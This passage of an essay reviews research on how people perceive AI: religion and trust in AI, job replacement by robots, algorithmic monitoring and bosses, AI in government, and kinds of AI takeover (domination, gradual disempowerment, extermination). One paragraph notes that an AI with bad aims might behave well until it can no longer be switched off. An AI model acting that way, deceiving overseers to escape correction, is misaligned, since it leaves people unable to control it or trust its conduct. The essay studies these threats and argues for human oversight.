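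The effect has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. None of the five effects differed reliably from zero. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, gives a correlation of 0.03 or less between thinking about God and relying on AI in four of them. Moore and colleagues could not say why their results differed from the original ones, and they did not repeat the three other experiments.

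Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions to think about God and on what they already think of AI. That is possible, but an effect that disappears when other researchers use nearly the same procedure is poor evidence about how believers respond to AI in daily life. The first step of the explanation, that thinking about God makes people feel smaller, may still be right. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a study in Japan, found that writing about God had this effect.

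Surveys of religious people give mixed results. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were moderate (0.31 and 0.33) and remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

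A general habit of asking for moral advice accounted for most of the link. Religious participants also consulted more of the 13 other sources on the list, none of which were religious. A belief that chatbots are trustworthy moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Seeing chatbots as humanlike made no reliable difference once the researchers considered the other factors. Believers in these samples may therefore ask a chatbot for much the same reason they ask a friend, without seeing anything divine in it.

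*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports the opposite result. In a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, those who were more religious also saw AI as more of a threat. The paper suggests that one reason may be moral objections to interfering with nature, or "playing God".

The two sets of findings are compatible, because one concerns how often people ask a chatbot for advice and the other concerns what they think AI will do to the world. A churchgoer might ask ChatGPT how to apologise to her sister and still worry that AI will displace something sacred. Religious leaders have objected even to asking AI for advice. Zheng and colleagues note that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle, and that a Catholic website removed the clerical title from its AI "priest" within two days of its launch, after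 a public backlash.

### People who treat chatbots as divine

A few people have gone further and made AI an object of worship. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". It attracted few people and did not last long. Chereș and colleagues describe more recent cases in which some internet users have said that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT, while others have shared prayers to AI or read its answers as scripture.

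To study religious ideas about AI, researchers collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including ones on Christianity, philosophy and future technology. A language model extracted 7,857 short religious or spiritual claims, and software grouped similar ones. Some users hoped AI would make them immortal or guide humanity to a better world, while others saw it as the Antichrist or a false idol. Some also compared writing a prompt to praying, and said a model that nobody can fully explain is like a mystery of faith.

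These posts cannot show how common such beliefs are, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI". They also searched for "I ask AI for life advice" and classed it as prayer and ritual, although a person can ask for advice without treating the adviser as sacred. A post about AI gods might be a joke, a warning or a philosophical argument. The collection is better evidence of the roles people can imagine for AI, including how different people can see the same system as a saviour or a devil.

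The hopeful and fearful posts differ mostly in the intentions they attribute to AI. Both describe something with superhuman knowledge or power, so power alone does not decide whether people are hopeful or fearful. Likewise, the Americans who chose God as their metaphor for AI trusted it no less than others did.

### What it would take to trust an all-powerful machine

People would have to see a machine as good before they trusted it as many believers trust God, and they may be slow to do so. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to judge actions by their overall consequences, and distrust advisers who do. Someone who thinks a machine would sacrifice one person to save five may worry about being the one sacrificed, whereas a trusted god is supposed to care about each believer.

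The machine would also need to keep its promises when nobody could force it to. Familiarity might help people trust it, since they can already talk to a chatbot at any hour and get an answer, unlike with a silent god. But if an agreeable manner were enough to earn trust, people could come to trust a machine that wasn't good.

Whether the trust was warranted would depend on what the machine aimed at and how people knew. Many believers regard perfect goodness as part of what "God" means, so a being that lacked it would not be God, but people can't settle a machine's aims by definition. They would have to judge from how developers built it, how it behaved in tests and what researchers could learn about its inner workings. Good behaviour while people can still switch a system off is limited evidence of how it would behave once they can't, because a system with bad aims would also have reasons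 to behave well until then.

Believers who see innocent people suffer often conclude that God has reasons they cannot understand. That may be reasonable if God is perfectly good and knows everything, but assuming the same of a machine could be disastrous. Suppose a system that ran a country's hospitals stopped sending medicine to one town. If everyone assumed it had a wise reason, they would have no way to discover that it had made a mistake or did not care about the patients. People would need to check while someone could still overrule the system and send the medicine.

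## Being replaced, judged or governed by a machine rather than a person

A human official could also stop sending medicine to one town, out of spite or carelessness. Surveys can't easily show whether people would be more afraid of a machine that did the same, because survey questions usually describe machines and people doing different things. An experiment can keep the loss the same and change only whether a person or a machine inflicts it. Most such experiments are about work, where machines already take jobs, monitor staff and assign tasks.

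### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

The best-known example is *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019). The team ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

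In the basic scenario, a firm needs to cut costs and can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) gives the results of the first few studies. When participants imagined this happening to others, 67% preferred the firm to hire people, but only 40% did when they imagined being among the employees replaced. Most would therefore rather lose their own job to a robot.

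Accounts of the study's design differ. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) says the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two perspectives. Big Think gives slightly lower figures, 62% and 37%, for a sample of 300, and says the same people answered both questions. Random assignment would provide better evidence, since people who answer both questions may notice the contrast and adjust their answers.

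In a follow-up study, 251 people reported how sad, frustrated or angry they would feel. They reacted more strongly to robots than to human replacements when other people lost their jobs, but less strongly when the jobs were their own. The researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, about a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. They too would rather lose their jobs to robots than to other people. People who had recently become unemployed reacted the same way, so the result does not depend entirely on people imagining a loss they have never experienced.

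Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to threats to self-worth. An accountant whose firm replaces her with another accountant may wonder what the newcomer has that she lacks. If the firm installs software instead, she is less likely to compare herself with it and take the decision as a judgment of her worth. Participants rated robots as less threatening to their identity than human replacements. According to TUM, the threat to self-worth was also lower when the new employees relied on technology such as AI to do the work.

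People saw robots as worse for their economic future than human replacements, however. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise a machine's advantage over them may be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete. An accountant who loses her job to another accountant can apply to other firms, but software that can do her work at one firm can do it at all of them. Boston University reports that the threat to self-worth consistently outweighed this economic worry when people thought about their own jobs. That threat matters less when they think about someone else's job, which would explain why they then prefer human replacements. They may also reason that a human replacement would at least earn a wage.

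The study gives little reason to think that people fear robots less, although it is often described as showing that they mind robots less. It measured sadness, frustration and anger, which are different emotions from fear. Its closest measure to fear was the expected threat to people's economic future, and participants saw robots as the greater threat.

No one appears to have repeated these experiments since capable chatbots became available. The effect on self-worth depends on people not comparing themselves with machines, which may have been easier when "robot" suggested an arm on an assembly line. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. A lawyer who is proud of her writing may be more bothered by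 a chatbot that writes well than a welder would be by a welding robot.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, describes the fear of losing work to AI as a threat to professional identity and self-worth as well as income. This is consistent with the 2019 results, because the review does not compare AI with human rivals, and being replaced by a machine can hurt a worker's pride and still hurt it less than being replaced by a colleague. But the review suggests that being replaced by AI now threatens workers' pride more than the word "robot" implies.

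### Who is watching

Machines can also monitor people who keep their jobs. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 participants to test whether people mind monitoring less when no human sees the data.

In the first experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them while they took a test. An algorithm analysed the data in one version and a human analyst in the other. Both versions promised the same improvement and sent feedback by text message. The students expected their choice to take effect, and 79% chose the algorithm. After the test, 36% of those who thought a person was involved wrote about feeling judged, compared with 17% of those who thought only an algorithm was involved.

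In the second, 215 business students compared two job offers with the same pay in the same city. Both companies made staff wear a badge that tracked their social interactions. The students preferred the company where an algorithm controlled the badge. They expected to feel freer there and to worry less about what others thought of them. These two expectations statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the preference.

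The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 for the first four experiments.

| Participants | What they rated | Algorithm tracks them | Person tracks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 students | Willingness to use the app | 5.10 | 3.81 |
| 215 business students | Likelihood of taking the job | 3.54 | 2.66 |
| 1,101 employed adults | Willingness to accept tracking | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 1,063 adults | How motivated they would feel | 4.91 | 4.73 (stranger), 4.64 (coworker) |

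The gap was widest in the first two experiments, in which each participant compared an algorithm with a person. In the other two, each participant read about only one arrangement, and the gap was less than half a point. People therefore seem to have a clear preference when they compare the two, but algorithmic tracking does not feel very different from human tracking to someone who considers only one of them.

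In the fourth experiment, 82% of participants liked their situation at an imaginary company that did not monitor them, compared with 47% when an algorithm monitored them and about 41% when a person did. Being monitored at all therefore affected approval more than whether a person or an algorithm did the monitoring. Among people who disliked being monitored, those monitored by an algorithm were the least inclined to quit.

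The researchers think this is because algorithms do not judge people. This is consistent with research in which people attribute far less mind to AI systems than to humans. A program without opinions can't think badly of anyone, so seeing little mind in a machine makes it less threatening here, although it might worry someone who needed mercy from the machine.

### Bias without a bigot

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies in which people read about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. When an algorithm rather than a person made the biased decisions, participants were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

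Participants saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions than behind a person's, and this accounted for much of the difference in outrage. It fits the earlier finding that intended harm feels worse than accidental harm. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than a person, reduced inequality, so people seem to treat an algorithm's decisions, good or bad, as less revealing of anyone's character.

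Outrage is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. A prejudiced manager might reject a few dozen women in a year, while a widely used hiring program could reject thousands across many firms without alarming anyone. People might be slower to resist a takeover through systems with no apparent ill will than a coup by a general who despised them.

When people think a person would be unfair, they may even want a machine to decide instead. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) analysed a large set of consumer surveys about decisions affecting the respondents' own welfare. Respondents often preferred to leave the decision to an algorithm, especially when it offered some advantage over a human. The surveys varied which of the two was more accurate, faster or cheaper, and which drew on private information.

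Research on managers gives a similar but less consistent picture. In the earlier work reviewed in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), some studies found that AI management reduces motivation because workers think it reduces them to numbers and lacks the capacity for respect or empathy. Others found higher productivity when workers value the machine's consistency and impartiality. Workers who expect bias from human managers are particularly likely to value these qualities, so some of the apparent liking for algorithms reflects a low opinion of human managers.

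### What an algorithmic boss does to a worker's status

Workers who don't feel judged by an algorithm may still worry that others will think less of them for working under one. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) found in five preregistered studies that people expected an algorithmic boss to lower their standing.

In one study, 229 Americans with full-time jobs and human managers rated their status at work, then imagined that an AI-based algorithm had replaced their boss. Their average status rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. In a later study, 802 people read about a remote job in data management that either they or a colleague had accepted. They rated the job's status lower when the manager was an algorithm (3.69 on average) than when it was a person (4.09), whether the job was their own or a colleague's.

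Jago and colleagues propose that workers managed by algorithms lose status because people think algorithms can manage only simple work. Someone who hears that software supervises a colleague may conclude that the colleague does nothing difficult. Participants rated jobs under an algorithm as less complex, and those ratings accounted statistically for some of the lost status. The researchers point out that algorithms can manage quite complicated work, so the inference may often be wrong.

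The last study tested whether experience would change people's minds. Before ChatGPT's release, 202 people invented names for a coffee shop while a manager gave them feedback and a score. The manager was always GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, but half of the participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an algorithm expected the company to see them as lower in status, and they still thought so after the task. They also felt the company had treated them with less respect.

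This comparison is particularly clean because the groups differed only in what they believed about their manager. But the task was short, and nobody could lose more than a one-dollar bonus. People also knew much less about language models then. An employee in 2026 who reports to an AI system has seen such systems do difficult things, so she may not conclude that her work is simple.

The loss of status under an algorithmic boss is compatible with the finding that robots threaten self-worth less than human rivals do, because the two situations prompt different comparisons. A worker who loses her job compares herself with whatever replaces her, and a machine hardly counts as a rival. Someone managed by an algorithm looks instead to colleagues who still have a human boss, and may feel that the company did not think her worth a manager's time.

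Lower status did not make people avoid jobs with an algorithmic manager altogether. When Jago and colleagues offered 202 people not in full-time work a look at real job postings, 51% asked for ones with an algorithmic manager and 49% for ones with a human manager. Curiosity may explain some of this, and so may the pandemic, which had made jobs scarce. Some people may also have expected a small loss of respect and not cared much.

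### AI in six occupations

The studies so far mostly concern Americans and Europeans. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people, 500 in each country, how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all afraid") to 100 ("extremely afraid").

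Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, while AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human traits the job needs. Waytz (2014) had found something similar with robots, which people accepted more readily in emotional jobs if they seemed to convey more emotion. To test the idea, Dong and colleagues had each person rate how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative someone in each job should be. Participants also watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each trait. The researchers then counted the matches:

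match = number of the 8 traits on which AI's rated potential ≥ the level the job requires

Suppose a woman in Mexico thinks a judge needs a fairness score of 90 and a warmth score of 60, and that AI could reach 80 for fairness and 65 for warmth. AI then matches the job on one of the two traits, because she thinks it could be warm enough but not fair enough.

Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear, as predicted. But the number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, so it is almost useless for predicting how afraid a particular person will be. It explained 40% of the variation between averages by country and occupation, partly because averaging removes many personal differences, such as a tendency to choose high numbers. The 40% also includes general differences between the six occupations, and it fell to about 15% when the researchers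 allowed for those.

In China, Japan and Turkey, the least fearful countries, however, more matches did not go with less fear. The model also substantially underestimated how afraid people were of AI judges, so something other than missing traits must add to that fear. It could be a judge's power to imprison people, although Dong and colleagues did not test this.

Their data also help test whether fear of AI comes from seeing machines as human. People who thought AI could become warmer, fairer or more imaginative were neither more nor less afraid of it in general. The only factor in the model that made a difference, and a small one, was whether AI fell short of what a role required. A person can therefore fear an AI judge because it is not human enough, without imagining that it has human ambitions.

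Unlike the experiments about work, the survey did not ask how afraid people were of human judges or managers. Someone who rates their fear of an AI judge at 80 might rate their fear of a human judge at 75, especially in a country with corrupt courts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that asking only about fear may also have raised the scores. These results are compatible with the preference for algorithms in *Worse Than Human?*, because people can fear an AI decision-maker and still prefer it to the person who would otherwise decide.

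### AI in place of politicians

The Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid surveyed Europeans for its *European Tech Insights 2019*. About a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

Two years later, the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about a more specific proposal to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give their seats to an AI with access to people's data. In the European countries surveyed, 51% supported the idea. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% in Britain opposed it. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be wrong by six points, but the difference between China and the United States is much larger than that.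 It is also consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding of low fear of AI in China and high fear in the United States.

This result does not show that half of Europeans would welcome an AI takeover, because the question combined two proposals. The first, having fewer politicians, is popular in many countries for reasons unrelated to AI, and some respondents could have said yes mainly for that reason. The proposal would also have left other members in parliament, who could presumably outvote the AI or pass a law to remove it.

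Similar answers about human experts also show dissatisfaction with politicians. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported that roughly three in ten Americans thought government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions. They argued that many people dislike political conflict and want somebody competent and disinterested to deal with it. An AI system can seem to fit that description unusually well, since it has no party, no donors and no career to protect. Respondents who pictured such a system were endorsing impartial administration, and may have thought little about who would control the system.

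The wording also makes the two European surveys hard to compare. Only the later question mentioned the politicians who would lose their seats, so the rise from a quarter to a half may not reflect growing trust in AI. Both surveys also took place before ChatGPT, so respondents were judging a fairly abstract possibility.

A survey testing whether people prefer machines to human rulers would have to describe both as having the same powers. Researchers could ask some respondents about an AI that holds a fifth of the seats in parliament and others about a panel of unelected experts that holds the same share. Views of politicians would affect both groups' answers, so a difference between the groups would reflect their views of AI.

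### From one boss to permanent rule

Even a perfect comparison between a human boss and an algorithmic one would leave out much of what people fear in a takeover. An employee who hates her algorithmic manager can quit. Raveendhran and Fast used the intention to quit as a measure of unwillingness to accept tracking, which makes sense only if there are other employers. A takeover would leave nowhere to go, and people who tolerate an algorithmic manager may feel very differently about one they can't escape.

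The machines in these experiments also had human owners. A company chose the algorithm and could presumably replace it if it made too many mistakes. People found robots more threatening when Złotowski and colleagues told them that the robots could ignore human commands, but none of the algorithmic bosses had this ability. Participants who accepted them may have been trusting the people behind them.

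The reasons people gave for preferring machines might also not apply after a takeover. An algorithm that tracks someone's typing doesn't seem to judge them, but a system that had seized power would presumably act on its own aims, and people might well see its treatment of them as deliberate. In Raveendhran and Fast's third experiment, people were less willing to accept tracking when the company used the results to make decisions about staff. They still preferred the algorithm, but the decisions concerned only their jobs.

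People's self-worth might also be less protected if machines governed everyone. Losing a job to a robot hurts less than losing it to a colleague because it does not rank the worker below another person. Under machine government, nobody would need to feel inferior to a human rival either, but people might still feel humiliated as a species, which these studies did not measure. The economic worry would probably grow, since it already depends on the belief that a machine's advantage is permanent.

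The reversal that Granulo and colleagues found doesn't clearly predict how people would feel about a takeover either. Participants preferred that humans take other people's jobs and that robots take their own, but a takeover would affect them and everyone else at the same time. A person might prefer a human ruler, who would eventually die, when she thinks about her children's future, but prefer a machine when she thinks about her own pride.

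Most participants compared a machine with an ordinary colleague, analyst or manager, but the human equivalent of an AI takeover is a dictator whom nobody can remove. People who know what dictators have done might prefer a machine they know nothing about, or they might prefer a human dictator, whom they at least think they understand. Neither preference would show whether a human takeover would be better.

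An experiment could test fear of takeover more directly by describing a government with fixed policies on food, work, travel and punishment. Half of the participants would read that a ruling family made the decisions, and half that an AI system did. Some in each group would read that citizens could vote the ruler out, and the rest that nobody ever could. If permanent rule alarmed people equally in both cases, they would seem to fear the loss of control itself. If it alarmed them more when the ruler was an AI, that would be evidence of an additional fear of machines that studies of jobs and badges could easily have missed.

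## Being out-competed, ruled or exterminated as three different fears

People who tell a pollster that they are "very concerned" about AI may fear different things. A translator may expect software to take her work. Someone else may dread a machine ruler that nobody could vote out, even though it might keep everyone fed, employed and safe. A third person may expect machines to kill everyone. These outcomes differ in what people would lose and in what the machine would have to be like, so a good reason to fear one may be no reason to fear another.

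### What people would lose

Being out-competed means losing work, status or influence to a more capable agent. Domination means living under another agent's uncontrolled power, even if that agent treats its subjects well. Enslavement is domination in which the agent also exploits its subjects. Extermination is the killing of all or nearly all humans, on purpose or as a side effect.

| Outcome | What people lose | What the agent must be like |
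|---|---|---|
| Out-competition | Their position | Better or cheaper at what people do, with or without any aims of its own |
| Domination | Their freedom | Able to override people's choices when they cannot stop it |
| Enslavement | Their freedom and the fruits of their work | Dominant, and in want of something people can provide |
| Extermination | Their lives | Able to kill nearly everyone, and either hostile or indifferent |

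The fear of being out-competed requires the fewest assumptions about the agent. Spreadsheets, which have no goals, put many bookkeeping clerks out of work. An agent would need far more power to exterminate people, but not necessarily any ill will. Stephen Hawking compared this to engineers drowning ants when they flood land for a hydroelectric project. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine built to make paperclips that ends up using people as raw material.

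Enslavement requires a motive that the other outcomes do not, because owners must get something out of their slaves. Human rulers have needed labourers, soldiers and taxpayers, and the gods of many religions want worship or sacrifice. It is harder to say why aliens capable of interstellar travel would want human labour. A machine that did every job better than people would also have little reason to enslave them. The fears of being surpassed and of being forced to work are therefore consistent only if machines surpass people at some tasks but still need them for others, such as repairing power stations.

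### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose an AI system governs a country well. It prevents famines and wars and lets people live as they like, but nobody can overrule it. On a common view of freedom, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. The AI's subjects may be very free in this sense.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people it affects. Because domination requires only the capacity to interfere, a slave whose owner never gives an order is still unfree. A law can be compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively contest it when it ignores their interests.

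Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to AI. He starts from a remark attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1970, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. According to Sparrow, many people who worry about such machines focus on making them care about human welfare. He thinks this would not be enough, because a friendly superintelligence could still interfere in people's lives whenever it liked, as a kind owner can with a pet.

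A defender of the kind ruler might reply that such a ruler would consult people before acting and do only what they wanted. Sparrow answers that power must be "hostage to reason", which means rulers have to justify their decisions and citizens can stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit it. Even if it never wanted to harm anyone, people would be safe only because of what it happened to want.

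Sparrow considers one exception, a machine designed so that it could not want anything against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Making its motives unchangeable would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

He adds that domination would change how people behave even if the ruler never used its power. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without having to flatter or defer. A woman might think the AI's water policy is foolish while her mother waits for an operation that the same AI will schedule. She may keep quiet even though the AI has never punished a critic.

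Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think this account gives too much weight to unused power. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On their view, a ruler who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and the main question about a kind AI is how confident people can be that it will stay kind. Pettit replies that people could then make themselves freer by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, which seems more like servility than freedom.

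Thomas Simpson raises a different problem. A large enough group of citizens could always band together and overpower the rest, so if the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, nobody in any society is free. A republican can answer that such a group would first have to organise, while a single AI ruler could act at once. That difference makes the AI's power more troubling, but a republican who relies on it concedes that the probability of interference matters.

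Under Pettit's definition, an all-powerful God would also dominate everyone if he were free to act otherwise. Many believers who trust him do not feel unfree. Sparrow could reply that they are mistaken about their freedom, but their example still suggests that people may not fear domination by a ruler they trust, even if philosophers have good reason to object to it.

### Comfortable obsolescence

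In a different future, machines do all the paid work, everyone receives a generous income, and elected governments still control the machines. People have lost their position but kept their freedom and their lives. Some would be delighted, but others would miss being needed. The experiments on job replacement suggest that they might also worry that their skills would never be worth anything again.

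In this future, people are merely out-competed as long as they control the source of their income. If the machines or their owners could stop the payments, people would depend on their goodwill, much as they would under the kind ruler, and could not threaten to strike because nobody would need their work.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how one situation could turn into the other in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. AI could weaken this dependence in steps:

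1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles.
2. Firms and governments that rely on people fall behind those that use AI, so most of them switch.
3. Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. Those who gain from the change use their wealth and influence to shape laws and opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

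People could lose power without any machine planning a takeover or even wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this process with states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent. A government that raised its money from data centres and kept order with machines might hold elections for years, but it would lose little by ignoring a general strike. In the worst case, people might no longer be able to get what they need to live.

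Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that people must be economically useful to keep their power. They do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in many democracies because they vote in large numbers. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and so have a reason to protect pensions, and machines would have no such reason. Citizens could also use their votes early on to secure a share in the machines' earnings. The argument gives a plausible way for people to lose control, but it rests on theory and historical comparison, which do not establish how likely this is.

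Gradual disempowerment is not clearly a form of domination either, because Pettit's definition requires an agent with the power to interfere. People might be powerless among competing firms and AI systems, none of which controlled the rest. This would still be an AI takeover if AI systems together decided humanity's future against people's wishes.

### An end without pain

If machines killed everyone in their sleep, nobody would suffer or live under a tyrant. If people still think this would be terrible, their fear of extermination cannot be only a fear of pain or of being ruled.

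Most people probably think human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about humanity going extinct within about a century. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said good. Participants in one of the American samples also compared painful with painless extinction. On average, they thought both were bad, but considered painful extinction worse.

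Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to tell which of these losses matters more to people. His test asks them to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone, then say whether the step from peace to near-extinction or the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse. The first step is much worse by number of deaths, but someone who cares most about humanity's long future will choose the second, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild.

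Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of this question. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that killed 80% or 100% of the world's population. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned variants. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%, and so judged extinction to be uniquely bad. It covers only the large majority who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

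| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any surviving humanity will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people did not judge human extinction uniquely bad unless they read that the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues think participants felt strongly for the victims and neglected the long term. The version about zebras supports this, because people presumably felt less for each dead zebra and paid more attention to the loss of the species. The sterility version, in which nobody dies, had a similar effect in Britain, but the difference in America was smaller and not statistically significant.

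People who work to prevent human extinction, or consider preventing it the most important cause, answered very differently. Of the 28 who read the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad. So a researcher and a member of the public could both say they fear extermination by AI, with the researcher thinking mainly of a lost future and the member of the public thinking mainly of billions of deaths.

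The difference may partly reflect what comes to mind. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the most strongly endorsed were the loss of human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Seeing the future mentioned in the list may have had the same effect as the reminder in the earlier experiment. Schubert and colleagues asked how bad the outcomes were, not how afraid people felt, and none of their versions mentioned AI or anyone who wanted the deaths. People might react more strongly to a deliberate killing.

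The fear of extinction is broader than the fear of extermination, because humanity could die out without anyone being killed. Machines could make everyone infertile, or people could gradually stop having children because they preferred artificial companions.

### A few people kept like animals

Machines might also kill nearly everyone and keep a few thousand people in a pleasant reserve. A poll about human extinction would miss this outcome because humanity would survive, even though most people would be exterminated and the rest dominated. Minsky's version, in which machines keep all of humanity as pets, involves only domination.

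Most of the participants who judged the first 80% of deaths worse than the last 20% would probably see the reserve as only slightly better than extinction. But the survivors in the experiment's scenario could recover, whereas people in a reserve could rebuild only if their keepers let them. Someone who cares most about humanity's future might therefore think a catastrophe that killed 80% of people and left the rest free was much better than the reserve. Researchers on existential risk similarly count the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive.

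A machine would need a motive, such as curiosity or affection, to keep people in a reserve. An indifferent machine might leave some people alive, as builders leave rats under a city, but it would not feed them. People who imagine becoming pets therefore assume that a machine will find them interesting or lovable, while those who imagine being like the ants in Hawking's flooded anthill assume that it won't care about them.

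The people in the reserve might be content, especially if they had been born there and knew nothing else, but on Pettit's account that would not make them free. Readers who find the reserve horrifying are probably reacting to the inhabitants' dependence, or to the deaths that came before, because daily life there could be safer and more comfortable than it is for most people now.

### Whether people hold the fears separately

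People can distinguish these outcomes, but the same person may fear all of them. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans about 16 concerns, which it compiled partly from what people say about AI online. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read only a one-sentence definition of each, and the rest also read a longer description with examples.

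The table shows six of the concerns. The ranges in the last three rows follow from the ranking and some average ratings that a reader listed in a comment on the shorter post *What concerns people about AI*.

| Concern | Rank of 16 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian governments or others using AI for control | 3 | 3.05 |
| AI eliminating jobs | 4 | 2.80 |
| A few people, companies or governments gaining too much power through AI | 5 | 2.74 |
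| Weaponised drones that choose their own targets | 6 | 2.5 to 2.74 |
| Humans ceding more and more control to AI | 7 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Superintelligence | 13 | 2.24 to 2.7 |

Misinformation ranked first, scams second and the suffering of AI systems last. Participants were clearly more worried about authoritarian use of AI than about ceding control to AI or superintelligence. This matches Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about human misuse of AI than about autonomous AI. The order in the middle of the list is less certain because many of the margins of error overlap.

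People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest. All the correlations between concerns were positive, with an average of 0.48, and in a factor analysis a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. That factor may be a general worry about AI, but it may also partly reflect some people's tendency to give everything a high rating. The other half of the variation could reflect separate fears as well as random differences.

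The study also could not cleanly separate fear of domination from fear of extermination. The short definition of superintelligence described a hypothetical AI that gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. The longer description added that one person might use it to control the world, that it might be beyond anyone's control, and that it could end all life on Earth. A participant who gave superintelligence a 4 could have been afraid of a human dictator, a machine ruler or death. Reading the longer descriptions made little difference to concern overall (0.14 points on average, not statistically significant).

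*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 British adults on four hopes and four fears for AI. The 85% who had heard of AI rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and scores of 1 to 3 counted as concerned.

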